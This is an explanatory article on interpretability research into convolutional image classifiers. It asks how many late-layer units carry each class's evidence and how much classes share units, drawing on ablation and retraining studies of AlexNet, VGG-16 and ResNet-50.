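# Do a few units carry most of the evidence for each class in a convolutional image classifier?

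## What would it mean for a few units to carry the evidence for a class?

A convolutional neural network is a program that recognises what an image shows by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which detects patterns in the output of the layer before. Engineers train it as a classifier by showing it labelled photographs and adjusting the numbers inside its layers until it usually produces the right label. The standard competition version of ImageNet, a common training set, has 1,000 classes, including hens and barbells. The same filters process every photograph, whatever its class, and the network produces a separate number for each class only at the very end.

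That arrangement leaves open how the network produces the number for "hen". The number might depend mostly on a handful of components, or on a great many, none of which matters much alone. Researchers have counted the components and reached very different answers, partly because "a few units carry the evidence" has several meanings. Those meanings can lead to different answers even in a network with ten units.

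### From a filter to a class score

A filter is a small grid of learned weights. The network slides it across its input and computes one number at each position, large where the local patch matches the filter and small elsewhere. The grid of these numbers is the filter's feature map. Most networks then set the negative values to zero. Filters in the first layer act on the image and tend to respond to edges. Later filters act on the feature maps of earlier ones, so they respond to textures and, in still later layers, to things that look like objects or parts of objects.

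The maps shrink along the way. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made this kind of classifier famous, takes in an image of 227 by 227 pixels, and its fifth and last convolutional layer, conv5, ends in 256 feature maps of 6 by 6, as Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, describe it. A unit is one such filter with its feature map or, where the network has boiled the map down to a single number, that number. (Papers also say filter, channel or neuron.)

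Between the last convolutional layer and the class scores sits the readout. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, set out its simplest form. The network averages each feature map over all positions, which gives one activation aᵢ per unit, multiplies each activation by a weight wᵢ, and adds up the results:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

All classes use the same activations, but each class has its own weights. A final softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

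The class score is a sum to which unit i contributes wᵢaᵢ, its weight for the class times its activation. *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models* (2024) uses this product as the unit's share of the relevance for a class. Zhou and colleagues treat the weight alone as the unit's importance for the class, but it is a poorer guide, because a unit with a large weight for "hen" adds nothing to the score of a hen photograph on which it has zero activation. Contributions also vary from one hen photograph to the next, so any claim about "the units for hens" is a claim about an average. A contribution to the score also need not change the probability. For example, a unit that adds 3 to every class's score leaves every probability unchanged.

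Many networks don't have this linear readout. AlexNet has two layers between conv5 and the final weighted sums, and each output of those layers depends on all the layer's inputs and passes through a nonlinear step. To get the linear form, Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers, add a convolutional layer with 1,024 units, and retrain. The share of ImageNet validation images on which the top guess was wrong rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and they had to add more convolutional layers to bring it down to 44.9%. The linear AlexNet is therefore a different network from the original. ResNet-50, a later and much deeper network, was designed to average its last feature maps.

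When the readout is not linear, a conv5 unit's contribution cannot be read from a list of weights, so researchers usually measure it by ablation. They fix the unit's output at zero, or at its average over many images, run the rest of the network as usual, and measure how far the class score falls. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, did this to AlexNet by zeroing a feature map and averaging the fall in score over all images of the class. The same method works for a set of maps at once. Neuroscientists used ablation earlier, but Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that silencing a single neuron in a living brain is technically hard, while researchers can silence any unit in an artificial network and record all the effects.

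In the linear case, ablation adds no information beyond the weights. Zeroing unit i lowers the score by exactly wᵢaᵢ, and fixing it at its average āᵢ lowers the score by wᵢ(aᵢ − āᵢ).

### Ten units and a score of 10

Suppose a late layer has ten units and a photograph gets a score of 10 for its class. Here are three ways the units could produce that score.

In case A, two units contribute 4 each and the other eight contribute 0.25 each. In case B, all ten contribute 1. In case C, each unit could contribute 2, which would make 20, but the readout caps the score at 10.

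| | All ten units | Largest unit removed | Two largest removed | Only the two largest kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 10 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Case B | 10 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Case C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

(Where all the units are equal, any two will do as "the two largest".)

Case A is concentrated evidence: a fifth of the units supply four fifths of the score. Case B is distributed evidence. In case C, ablating any single unit leaves the score unchanged, so a researcher who tested only single units would conclude that the layer has nothing to do with the class. In fact any five units are enough for the full score, and removing six lowers it to 8. The ten single-unit drops therefore add up to 10 in cases A and B but to 0 in case C. Probabilities behave much like the capped score in case C because they cannot rise above 1, so the cap is less contrived than it may look. With a single rival class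 at a score of 0, a fall in the score from 10 to 8 lowers the probability from 0.99995 to about 0.9997.

The network predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose the highest score among the other classes stays at 5.5 whichever units are removed. A set of units is then necessary if removing all of them together drops the class's score below 5.5, and sufficient if the score stays above 5.5 when every other unit in the layer is removed.

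In case A, the two big units are together both necessary and sufficient, since the score is 2 without them and 8 with them alone. Neither is necessary by itself, because the class still wins with a score of 6 when one is removed. In case B, any five units are necessary but not sufficient, because five units reach a score of only 5. In case C, any three units are sufficient, with a score of 6, but removing them doesn't change the score because the other seven still reach the cap. Making the class lose requires removing eight units.

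Removing a small set of units shows whether the rest of the layer is enough to identify the class. Testing whether the small set is enough on its own requires removing all the other units instead, and the result of one experiment does not predict the result of the other.

Case C differs from the others in its redundancy, meaning that more than one set of units provides the same information about the class. Some of these sets have no units in common, since three separate trios could each win alone. Case B is redundant to a lesser degree, because many different groups of six are enough but any two of them share at least two units.

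A layer can also be redundant in a way that ablation of the working network cannot detect. Suppose case A had an eleventh unit, an exact copy of one of the big ones, to which the readout gave a weight of zero. Ablating the copy would change nothing, and ablating the original would do as much damage as before. But a linear probe, meaning a new linear classifier trained on the outputs of the frozen network, could use the copy to recover what the original supplied. Ablation misses this redundancy in the layer's contents because it tests necessity and sufficiency only for the network's existing readout.

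Real networks probably contain a good deal of redundancy. Barrett and colleagues review one result in which about 5% of a network's parameters were enough to predict most of the others, and ablation studies that removed more than 85% of parameters with minimal loss of performance. Parameters are individual connection weights, and a unit has many of them, so these figures make redundancy between units plausible but don't measure it for any class.

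### Responding to a class and mattering for its score

The zero-weight copy shows that a unit can respond to hens and contain information about them without affecting the hen score. There are also other ways for a unit to have some of these three properties without the rest.

A unit that fires on grass will respond to most photographs of hens. It says little about whether the animal on the grass is a hen or a sheep. Conversely, a unit that is silent on hens and active on everything else is highly informative, and the readout can use it by giving it a negative weight for "hen". Zeroing that unit leaves the scores of hen photographs untouched, since it was at zero already. The damage appears on the other photographs, whose hen scores go up. (This is why it matters whether a study tests its ablated network on images of other classes as well.)

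A class score can even depend on a unit that carries no information about the class. If a unit has an activation of 1 on every image and a weight of 3 for "hen", it can't help distinguish a hen from a barbell. Setting it to zero still lowers the hen score by 3. Setting it to its average changes nothing, because its average is also 1.

In neuroscience, *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) calls a neural response sensitive to a feature if the two change together, specific to it if they still do so when some other feature stays fixed, and functional if it causes behaviour. All three properties come in degrees. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) likewise separates functionality, the causal role of a response further downstream, from the dimensions that relate the response to the stimulus. The distinction matters in practice because,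 as Barrett and colleagues note, neurons with no clear preference often contain substantial information about a task, especially when researchers analyse them as a population.

In an image classifier, a unit's class selectivity is how much more strongly it responds to one class than to the rest. Whether a few units carry the evidence for a class depends on how much each unit affects the class's score. Selectivity may predict that effect well, but this has to be tested by experiment.

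### The grandmother cell

In the most concentrated case, a single unit carries all the evidence for a class. Neuroscientists call the biological version a grandmother cell, a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) notes that the idea began as a joke, and that the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

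Agrawal and colleagues tested image classifiers for grandmother cells. A grandmother cell for cats is a unit that fires strongly on all cats and on nothing else, so it has high precision (most of the images that activate it are cats) and high recall (most cats activate it). The ten images that activate a unit most strongly cannot establish this, because they could all be cats even if the unit doesn't respond to most other cats.

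Conv5 in AlexNet has 256 units and the network distinguishes 1,000 classes, so at least 744 classes cannot have a grandmother cell in that layer. More generally, Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that when there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to several features. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, one can still work out which features are present if only a few are present at a time. The last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 units for the same 1,000 classes, so the number of units does not rule out a grandmother cell for every class there.

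A unit could pass the test of Agrawal and colleagues without being the sole carrier of the evidence for a class, because the test concerns only what the unit responds to. The readout might give the unit no weight, or the layer might contain five more units just like it. In the ten-unit layer, the extreme case is one unit that contributes 10 and nine that contribute nothing.

### Two meanings of "distributed"

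The opposite of a grandmother cell is usually said to be a distributed representation. Under the classic definition, from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations* (1986), many elements together represent each entity, and each element helps represent many entities. The philosopher Tim van Gelder later separated these two properties, as LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* recounts. A representation is extended if it uses many units for one item, and superposed if it uses the same units for different items. Extension makes a representation resistant to damage, because losing one unit out of many is not catastrophic. Van Gelder thought superposition was the better criterion for "distributed".

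Extended evidence and superposition need not occur together. A layer could use forty units for hens and a different forty for barbells, which would give each class extended evidence without superposition. Under the definition in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, a group of several cells can stand for one property, so this layer would count as grandmother-like.

Writers on image classifiers have used "distributed" for both ideas, and for the opposite of one of them. Agrawal and colleagues call a code distributed when a class needs many filters, and they count the use of different filters for different classes as further evidence of distribution. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues describe filters as distributed across classes "with little sharing". Under the 1986 definition, little sharing would be evidence against a distributed representation.

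It is safer to call the evidence for a class distributed only when the class's score or accuracy depends on many units, none of which matters much alone, as in case B. Overlap, the extent to which two classes depend on the same units, is a separate quantity. A layer can have high or low overlap whether each class depends on two units or two hundred.

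## How many late-layer units matter for one class?

Two early studies counted how many of the 256 units in AlexNet's conv5 layer are important for each class. Agrawal and colleagues reported in 2014 that most classes need around 30 to 40. Two years later, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues reported 9. Both groups used AlexNets trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of photographs with hand-drawn boxes around objects from 20 classes, such as cats, sofas and trains. Their figures differ almost entirely because they counted different things.

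### Retraining on the top k units

Agrawal and colleagues ran each boxed object through the network and kept only the largest value in each conv5 feature map, which turned every object into a list of 256 numbers. Discarding the positions of these values reduced ImageNet classification accuracy from conv5 outputs only slightly, from 43.2% to 41.5%.

They first looked for grandmother cells. For each unit and each class, they ranked all the objects by how strongly the unit responded and computed the ranking's average precision (AP), which is precision averaged over all levels of recall. For cats, AP is 1 if every cat ranks above every other object, and roughly the share of cats among the objects if the unit's response is unrelated to whether an object is a cat. They found units resembling grandmother cells for only a few classes, including bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, even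 the five best units lost precision sharply at modest recall, so a threshold low enough to catch a fair share of the class also let in many other objects.

To count the units that matter for each class, they trained a linear classifier (a support vector machine) for that class and ranked the 256 units by the absolute size of their weights. They then trained a new classifier on only the top k units and compared its AP with that of the classifier trained on all 256.

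| Units needed | Half of full AP, ImageNet training only | Half of full AP, after PASCAL training | 90% of full AP, ImageNet training only | 90% of full AP, after PASCAL training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Cat | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 2 | 30 | 25 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 1 | 35 | 30 |
| Horse | 10 | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Bird | 15 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
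| Sofa | 25 | 15 | 100 | 80 |
| Median of all 20 classes | 10 | 5 | 40 | 35 |

Across all 20 classes and both versions of the network, reaching half of the full performance took between 1 and 25 units, and reaching 90% took between 10 and 100. The phrase "around 30 to 40 for most classes" best fits the network with PASCAL training, where 11 of the 20 classes fall in that range.

The first few units account for a large part of the AP, and the rest add to it slowly. In the network trained only on ImageNet, the horse class reached half of its full AP with 10 units and 90% with 45. This result falls between case A of the ten-unit layer, where two units supply most of the score, and case B, where all ten contribute equally.

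These counts are coarse because the experiment tried only 17 values of k: 1, 2, 3, every multiple of 5 up to 50, and then 80, 100, 128 and 256. A count of 80 therefore means somewhere from 51 to 80. The apparent halving for cows, from 100 to 50, could be a drop from 81 to 50.

These counts are also upper limits, because the method tests only one set of each size and another set of the same size may do better. For example, if two units respond to nearly the same thing, the classifier may give both a high weight, so both enter the top k even though the second adds almost nothing. A search over all possible sets would avoid this, but there are far too many to try.

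The figure of one unit for "person" is somewhat suspect for a different reason. People are by far the most common class in PASCAL VOC, so even a useless unit has a fairly high AP for them, and half of the full AP is much easier to reach than it is for sofas. This affects the 90% figures less.

Agrawal and colleagues repeated the count in fc-7, the layer that feeds the class scores directly, and found the evidence more concentrated there. After PASCAL training, a single fc-7 unit was enough for half of the full AP in 18 of the 20 classes. Reaching 90% took a median of 7 or 8 units (2 for cars and people, 40 for sofas). With ImageNet training only, reaching 90% took between 8 and 40 units. Eight classes were recorded at exactly 40, which appears to be the search's upper limit, so the true numbers for those classes may be higher.

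### Zeroing one unit at a time

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues left the readout as it was. For each of 16 PASCAL classes, their measure of how much unit j matters is the average fall in the class score after its ablation:

δⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ (sᵢ − sᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)

where sᵢ is the score of image i with the whole network, sᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ its score without unit j, and N the number of images of the class. Each class then has 256 values of δ, one per unit. The researchers took the standard deviation σ of those values and called a unit discriminative if δⱼ > 2σ. By this rule 7 units are discriminative for cars, and the average over the classes is 9. For cars, a plot of the 256 values has a few high peaks, and the researchers attribute the low values of the other units to random noise. They conclude that the network draws its discriminative power from "just a few filters specialized to each class".

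### What a count of 9 can and cannot rule out

The two-sigma rule gives sensible answers for two of the three ten-unit layers described earlier. In case A, two drops are 4 and the other eight are 0.25, so σ is 1.5, the threshold is 3, and two units pass. In case B, all the drops are 1, so σ and the threshold are zero and all ten units pass. In case C, every single-unit drop is zero, so no unit passes.

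A less obvious weakness of the rule is that, with 256 units, several would pass by chance. If the values of δ were only Gaussian noise around zero, about 2.3% would lie more than two standard deviations above zero, so about 6 units would pass. The published average of 9 is not much higher, and the 7 for cars is barely higher. If the noise were centred a fifth of a standard deviation above zero, the expected count would be 9, so a layer without any standout units could produce the published average.

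The count also doesn't depend on the overall size of the effects. If every δ were a hundred times smaller, σ would be too, and the same units would pass.

The count does rule out a layer in which all units contribute about equally. The rule measures each δ from zero, not from the average δ, so if all the drops were close to 1, σ would be tiny and nearly all 256 units would pass. The count also weighs against some milder forms of distributed evidence. If the drops followed an exponential distribution, with many small ones and steadily fewer large ones, about 35 units would pass and account for roughly 40% of the summed drops.

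A few very large values can also raise σ enough that moderate ones fall below the threshold. Imagine that zeroing one unit lowers the score by 20, zeroing any of nineteen others lowers it by 2, and zeroing any of the remaining 236 has no effect. The threshold is then about 2.7, so only the first unit passes, even though the drops for the nineteen others add up to 38, nearly twice the first unit's 20.

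So the 9 alone cannot establish that evidence in conv5 is concentrated. The peaks in the plot for cars are better support, because the Gaussian explanation predicts a smooth tail rather than a few isolated high values. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also ran a stronger test, which doesn't depend on the threshold having any special meaning. They removed the selected units together and compared the damage with that from removing all the others.

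### Why 9 and 30 to 40 are compatible

Even without retraining, two ways of counting units can give quite different results for the same layer. In case A, two units pass the two-sigma rule, but it takes six to reach 90% of the score of 10, because the two large units supply 8 and each small one adds only 0.25. The two-sigma rule counts only the units that stand out, so a long tail of small contributions hardly affects it, but that tail can greatly raise the number of units needed to reach a fixed share of the total.

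Cars show the same pattern in the real data. After PASCAL training, 2 units gave half of the full AP and 25 gave 90%, and the two-sigma count of 7 lies in between. (The two groups trained on different years of PASCAL, so the units themselves need not be the same ones.)

The larger difference is the readout. Zeroing a unit measures how much worse AlexNet's existing readout performs without that unit when the other 255 remain. The retraining experiment measures how well a new classifier performs when its weights are trained on only k units. A unit can therefore matter in one experiment and not in the other. For example, the zero-weight copy described earlier has a δ of zero, but a new classifier could rely on it.

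The measures also differ, because the fall δ is computed only from images of the class itself, while AP depends on how those images rank against images of everything else. A unit that is inactive on cars and active on buses has a δ of zero for cars, but a new classifier can give it a negative weight to move buses down the car ranking. Agrawal and colleagues ranked units by absolute weight, so such a unit can enter their top 30.

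The number of units a readout needs depends partly on how it is trained, and readouts trained to use few units can need far fewer. So 9 should not be read as the number of conv5 units sufficient to recognise a class, or 35 as the number that AlexNet uses.

### What the important units respond to

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also asked whether the discriminative units detect parts that people have names for, such as wheels and legs. For each of the 256 units and each of the 16 classes, an annotator looked at the ten objects of that class that activated the unit most strongly, with the active regions highlighted. The annotator decided whether at least seven of the ten regions covered the same thing and, if so, named it. When two annotators answered the same question, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

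| What the unit responds to, average over classes | All 256 units | Discriminative units |
|---|---|---|
| A nameable part of the object | 7% | 40% |
| Background, such as grass or road | 3% | 4% |
| Something else consistent, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together | 10% | 30% |
| Nothing identifiable | 78% | 18% |

About 4 of the 9 discriminative units for a class respond to a nameable part. The bicycle units respond mainly to the wheels, some of them only to part of a wheel, such as the bottom edge. The cat units respond mainly to the head. Most of the horse units respond to the body and legs, and few to the head. The car units respond to parts spread more evenly over the vehicle.

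A second experiment supports this. The researchers blacked out parts of the photographs and left the network intact. The wheel was the only part that mattered much for bicycles. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, and windows mattered most for buses. The researchers suggest that the network relies on parts that are visible in most photographs of a class and vary little between them, which would explain why a horse's torso matters more than a dog's.

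The 40% is probably too high, because ten images are a lenient test. Annotators judged that 59 of the 105 parts labelled in the dataset had a unit responding to them, but only 34 parts could be located across the whole dataset, by one unit or a combination, with an AP above 0.3. One unit that annotators linked to wheels in photographs of cars also responded to cows' legs and cats' paws, so "responds to a wheel" describes its behaviour only on cars.

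Strongly activating images also don't show what suppresses a unit. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) looked for suppressing features in ResNet-50 by pasting a small patch into a corner of the 100 images that most activate each unit of the last convolutional layer. A random patch lowered average activation from 0.18 to 0.16, while a patch from the images that activate the unit least lowered it to 0.03. Among the units important for a class, they repeatedly found some that respond to features of that class and are suppressed by features of a closely related one. For example, one unit for Border collies responds less when features of a Leonberger, another dog breed, are present. This second finding rests on inspecting examples, but it suggests that some of the evidence for a class is the absence of features of related classes.

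### Counts on newer networks

The units that matter for one class are easier to count in ResNet-50 than in AlexNet, because ResNet-50's 2,048 last-layer units feed a linear readout. But several recent studies set the number of units, or a cut-off that limits it, in advance.

To select units for the Border collie and similar examples, Hesse and colleagues counted a ResNet-50 unit as important for a class if it supplied at least 5% of the total positive contribution to the class score, averaged over images. At most 20 units can meet this threshold in any network, because 20 units at 5% each would make up the whole total. If all 2,048 units contributed equally, each would supply about 0.05%, so none would count as important under this rule, but all of them would under the two-sigma rule.

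*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) uses a related rule. It treats a unit as relevant to a class if the unit's share of the class score exceeds a threshold on a large enough fraction of the class's images. The second condition excludes units that have a large effect on a few images and none on the rest. The purpose was to find units relevant to two classes at once, so the number of units per class was incidental.

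In other work, researchers choose the number of units themselves. In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) define the "core concept neurons" of a target, which can be a class score, as the set of units in the preceding layer, up to a maximum size the researcher picks, whose removal most changes which image patches excite the target. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) examines the ten most relevant units in the last feature layer of a ResNet-50 for classes such as giant panda and ambulance. Ten is a convenient number to examine, and choosing it doesn't imply anything about whether more units matter.

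*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) comes closer to measuring this, but for all classes together. The researchers sorted units into ten bands by weight, removed one band at a time and retrained. For ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, removing the top band left accuracy at about 10%, or chance, even after retraining. The networks recovered when any other band was removed. Using finer bands, the researchers traced the permanent damage to a narrow band around the top 0.1%. Since accuracy over all ten classes fell to chance, the whole network seems to need these units, and we can infer little from this about how many units carry the evidence for one class.

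The best recent evidence avoids a cut-off altogether. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, estimated the contribution of every unit in selected layers of ResNet-50 to the highest class score, for each of 50,000 ImageNet images. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up a unit's effect on the score in small steps between a baseline and its actual output, and the contributions of a layer's units sum to the score. They then summarised how unequal the contributions are with the Hoyer index, whose standard form is

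H = (√n − L₁/L₂) / (√n − 1)

for n units, where L₁ is the sum of the absolute contributions and L₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The index is 0 if all units contribute equally and 1 if a single unit contributes everything. Case B of the ten-unit layer has an index of 0 and case A an index of about 0.65.

In ResNet-50 the index rises with depth, and in every layer examined it is higher for contributions than for activations. So many units are active on an image but contribute little to its top score, and in later layers a smaller share of the units accounts for most of the contribution. This is consistent with the change from conv5 to fc-7 in AlexNet. However, the index describes only one image at a time. If frontal and side views of a car each depend on a different ten units, the index will be high for every photograph even though the class as a whole depends on twenty.

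Melander and colleagues removed the units that their method ranked highest for a whole class and measured the loss of accuracy. In their worked example, removing the top-ranked 2% of units greatly reduced accuracy on the black widow spider class and left other classes largely unaffected. In ResNet-50, 2% is about 5 to 41 units, depending on the block, and both of the AlexNet counts fall within that range.

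## Do different classes depend on different units?

When Melander and colleagues removed the units that matter most for black widow spiders from ResNet-50, most other classes kept their accuracy. At least one class therefore depends on units that the others can largely do without. Researchers compare the important units of many classes to find out how typical this is. These comparisons are easy to misread because two sets of units drawn at random from the same layer usually share some.

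### The top 50 units for 20 classes

Agrawal and colleagues found little overlap between the most discriminative units for different classes in AlexNet's conv5 layer, and more overlap between related classes. For each of the 20 PASCAL classes, they took the 50 most discriminative of the layer's 256 units, presumably ranked by absolute weight as in their counts. They then measured what fraction of one class's 50 units also appeared among another's. Two random sets of 50 would share about 9.8 units (50 × 50/256), so the fraction expected by chance is 0.195.

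The average overlap can't fall far below chance, though. The 20 sets have 1,000 places and only 256 units to fill them, so the average unit belongs to almost four sets. However the units are arranged, the average overlap must be at least 0.154, or 7.7 units out of 50, which is only about two units fewer than random sets would share. Individual pairs vary much more. Even with random sets, most pairs would share between 5 and 15 units, so a pair has to share more than 15 before a relationship between the classes becomes a likely explanation.

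Using the top 50 units also makes the comparison less informative, because most classes need fewer. The cat classifier reached 90% of its full average precision with 20 units, so the other 30 add little, and their selection may be close to arbitrary. That would bring the overlap between classes closer to what chance would produce.

If the ranking used absolute weights, a unit with a large positive weight for cats and a large negative one for dogs would also count as shared. So some of the extra overlap between related classes may come from units that help distinguish between those classes.

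### 105 units for 16 classes

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used ablation to find about 9 discriminative units per class. Across the 16 classes, 105 different units were discriminative for at least one class, compared with about 144 (16 × 9) if no classes had shared a unit. They concluded that different classes mostly have different discriminative units.

The fairer comparison is with the number that random sets would produce. (This calculation isn't in the paper.) A random set of 9 misses any given unit with probability 247/256, and sixteen such sets all miss it with probability (247/256)¹⁶, or about 0.56. The expected number of distinct units is

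256 × (1 − (247/256)¹⁶) ≈ 112

The observed 105 is slightly lower, which means slightly more sharing than chance, but the difference is too small to mean much because the random count has a standard deviation of about 4. The average of 9 is also rounded. An average of 8.5 would give an expected 107 units and 9.5 would give 116, so 105 doesn't indicate less sharing than chance in either case.

Most pairs of classes still have few discriminative units in common. Two random sets of 9 share about a third of a unit on average, and nearly three quarters of such pairs share none, so removing the units for cars would usually leave all the discriminative units for sheep in place. But sets this small would hardly overlap even if they were chosen at random, so the low overlap is no evidence that training gives each class its own units.

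A total close to 144 would have been evidence that different classes depend on different units, and a total of about 30 would have suggested that they share a common pool. The total of 105 rules out both extremes, but some pairs of classes could still overlap more than others. Cats and dogs might share several units while cats and trains share none, and the two effects could cancel in the total.

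Noise could also explain an overlap near chance, because units that pass the two-sigma rule through independent noise overlap at the chance rate.

### Opposite conclusions from low overlap

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2016) cite Agrawal and colleagues (2014) as having found the same thing. But Agrawal and colleagues took low overlap as a sign that the code is distributed, while Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues took it as a sign that the units are specialised.

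The 2016 inference is the better one, but its premise doesn't hold. It would be fair to call the units specialised if the sets for different classes overlapped clearly less than random sets do. With 105 distinct units, they overlap at least as much as random sets would.

The 2014 inference doesn't hold if "distributed" means that each class depends on many units, since overlap is independent of the number of units per class. That study's evidence for distribution is its count of 30 to 40 units per class. Low overlap does rule out a layer in which every class depends on the same few general-purpose units, and that may be closer to what Agrawal and colleagues had in mind.

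The second study also doesn't replicate the first, because one ranked units by their weights in a new classifier and the other by ablation. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* gives a reason to expect the two rankings to differ. On CIFAR-10, even among the 10% of neurons with the highest weights, only slightly more than 25% were also important for accuracy. On Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the agreement was better for the top 1% to 2% of weights and weak below that. These weights were inside the network, so the result applies only loosely to a newly trained classifier.

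### Why more classes mean more sharing

Whether a unit looks specialised also depends on how many classes the researchers test. Sixteen classes with 9 important units each would need only 144 different units, so a layer of 256 could have no overlap between classes. If all 1,000 ImageNet classes had 9 important units each in a layer of that size, the average unit would be important for about 35 classes.

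In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a much closer case. They used VGG-16, a deeper successor to AlexNet, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as ski resorts and bedrooms. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units. For each class, they ranked these units by how much accuracy on that class fell when they zeroed each unit alone, and they used the top 20 for their main tests. The 365 lists of 20 have 7,300 places in total, so each unit appears in the lists of about 14 classes on average.

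The last two columns of this table give the average number of units two classes would share if their sets were chosen at random and if they were chosen to overlap as little as possible.

| | Classes | Units per class | Units in the layer | Average classes per unit | Shared by two random sets | Lowest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, top 50 | 20 | 50 | 256 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
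| AlexNet, discriminative units | 16 | 9 | 256 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0 |
| VGG-16, top 20 | 365 | 20 | 512 | 14.3 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

In the VGG-16 row, the average unit serves 14 classes, but two random sets of 20 units share less than one unit on average, because 14 is a small part of 365 classes. A researcher who compares the top 20 units of two scene classes will therefore probably see separate units for each class, while listing the classes that one unit serves will make that unit appear general-purpose.

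The table also shows that, with many classes, the average overlap can't be much below chance. It can be well above chance if some units serve many more classes than others. A unit that serves m classes is shared by m(m − 1)/2 pairs of classes. Two units that serve 14 classes each therefore give 182 shared pairs in total, whereas one unit that serves 28 and one that serves none give 378. So in a network with hundreds of classes, the average overlap mostly measures how unevenly the classes are spread over the units. Finding out whether related classes share units requires looking at particular pairs.

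### Units that are important for many classes

Bau and colleagues measured this unevenness by counting, for each unit, the classes for which it is among the four most important units. With 365 classes and 512 units, the average is just under three classes per unit.

They compared this count with how closely the unit matches a concept that people can name. They marked the places in each image where the unit's activation is in its top 1%, and used a second network to mark the places that show a concept, such as a tree. The match score is the area where the two sets of marks overlap divided by the total area they cover. They tried 1,825 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours, and kept the best match for each unit.

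Units that are important for many classes match concepts better than units that are important for one class or none. The four most important units for ski resorts, for example, detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, all of which also occur elsewhere. Another unit detects aeroplanes, although no training label names them. This unit could help the network recognise all five scene classes related to aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway).

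The link between the two measures isn't very surprising. Trees, for example, appear in many kinds of scene, so a tree detector is useful for many classes. The list of concepts may also bias the scores towards shared units. A unit that matters for only one class might respond to something quite consistent, such as the typical layout of a bowling alley, and still score badly because that layout isn't on the list.

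Bau and colleagues also report that different combinations of units support different classes. Combinations allow a few units to distinguish many classes, even if no class has a unit to itself. For example, twelve units are enough to give each of 365 classes its own set of four, because there are 495 ways to choose four units from twelve.

AlexNet seems to contain similar units, judging by what they respond to. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that units that respond to grass do so in photographs of most classes commonly found outdoors, and that some units respond to wheels or legs in more than one class.

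Classes that share a unit can rely on it to very different degrees. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a filter that responds strongly to dogs (0.92 on the paper's selectivity scale) and more weakly to cats (0.31). Amplifying this filter to strengthen the cat classification would strengthen the dog classification more. When the researchers used only filters that respond more to the target class than to any other, their manipulations succeeded 76.3% of the time, compared with 58.9% without this restriction.

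### Do related classes share more units?

The clearest recent measurement of single units in a convolutional network covers five dog breeds. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) connected the 2,048 last-layer units of a ResNet-50 to an image generator. They changed the activation of one unit, generated an image from the new activations, and ran it through the classifier. They called a unit relevant to a breed if changing it altered the breed's probability by more than 0.15 on average over 100 images.

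Some units were relevant to a single breed and a few to several. One was relevant to Chihuahuas, Weimaraners, pugs and Schnauzers, and changing it altered features such as the dog's colour or snout length. If each breed had 20 relevant units chosen at random, the expected number common to all four would be about 0.00002, so even one shared unit is far more than chance would produce.

Wehrheim and colleagues also compared the breeds without a threshold, by correlating the effects of all 2,048 units across breeds. The effects were similar for Chihuahuas, Weimaraners and pugs but much less similar for Schnauzers and Border collies, so even dog breeds differ in how much they rely on the same units.

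No unit passed the threshold for Border collies. Their evidence could still be concentrated in a few units, because a probability close to 1 barely changes when the underlying score falls slightly. The method also differs from ablation, since a newly generated image can change the activations of every unit.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in vision transformers, which are not convolutional networks. For each class, the study looked for a small set of connections between parts of the network that is sufficient to recognise the class. It compared these sets using the Jaccard similarity, the number of connections in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The sets for two breeds of corgi were much more similar to each other than to those for revolvers or fish, and the set for revolvers was most similar to those for rifles and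 assault rifles.

Żukowska and colleagues also repeated the search for the same class with different photographs, and the resulting sets of units had a similarity of only 0.6 to 0.8. They attribute this to redundancy in the network, though noise in the selection may contribute. Since even sets for the same class don't fully overlap, a similarity of 0.5 between two classes would be closer to the practical maximum than it appears. The AlexNet overlaps would be easier to interpret with a same-class similarity for comparison.

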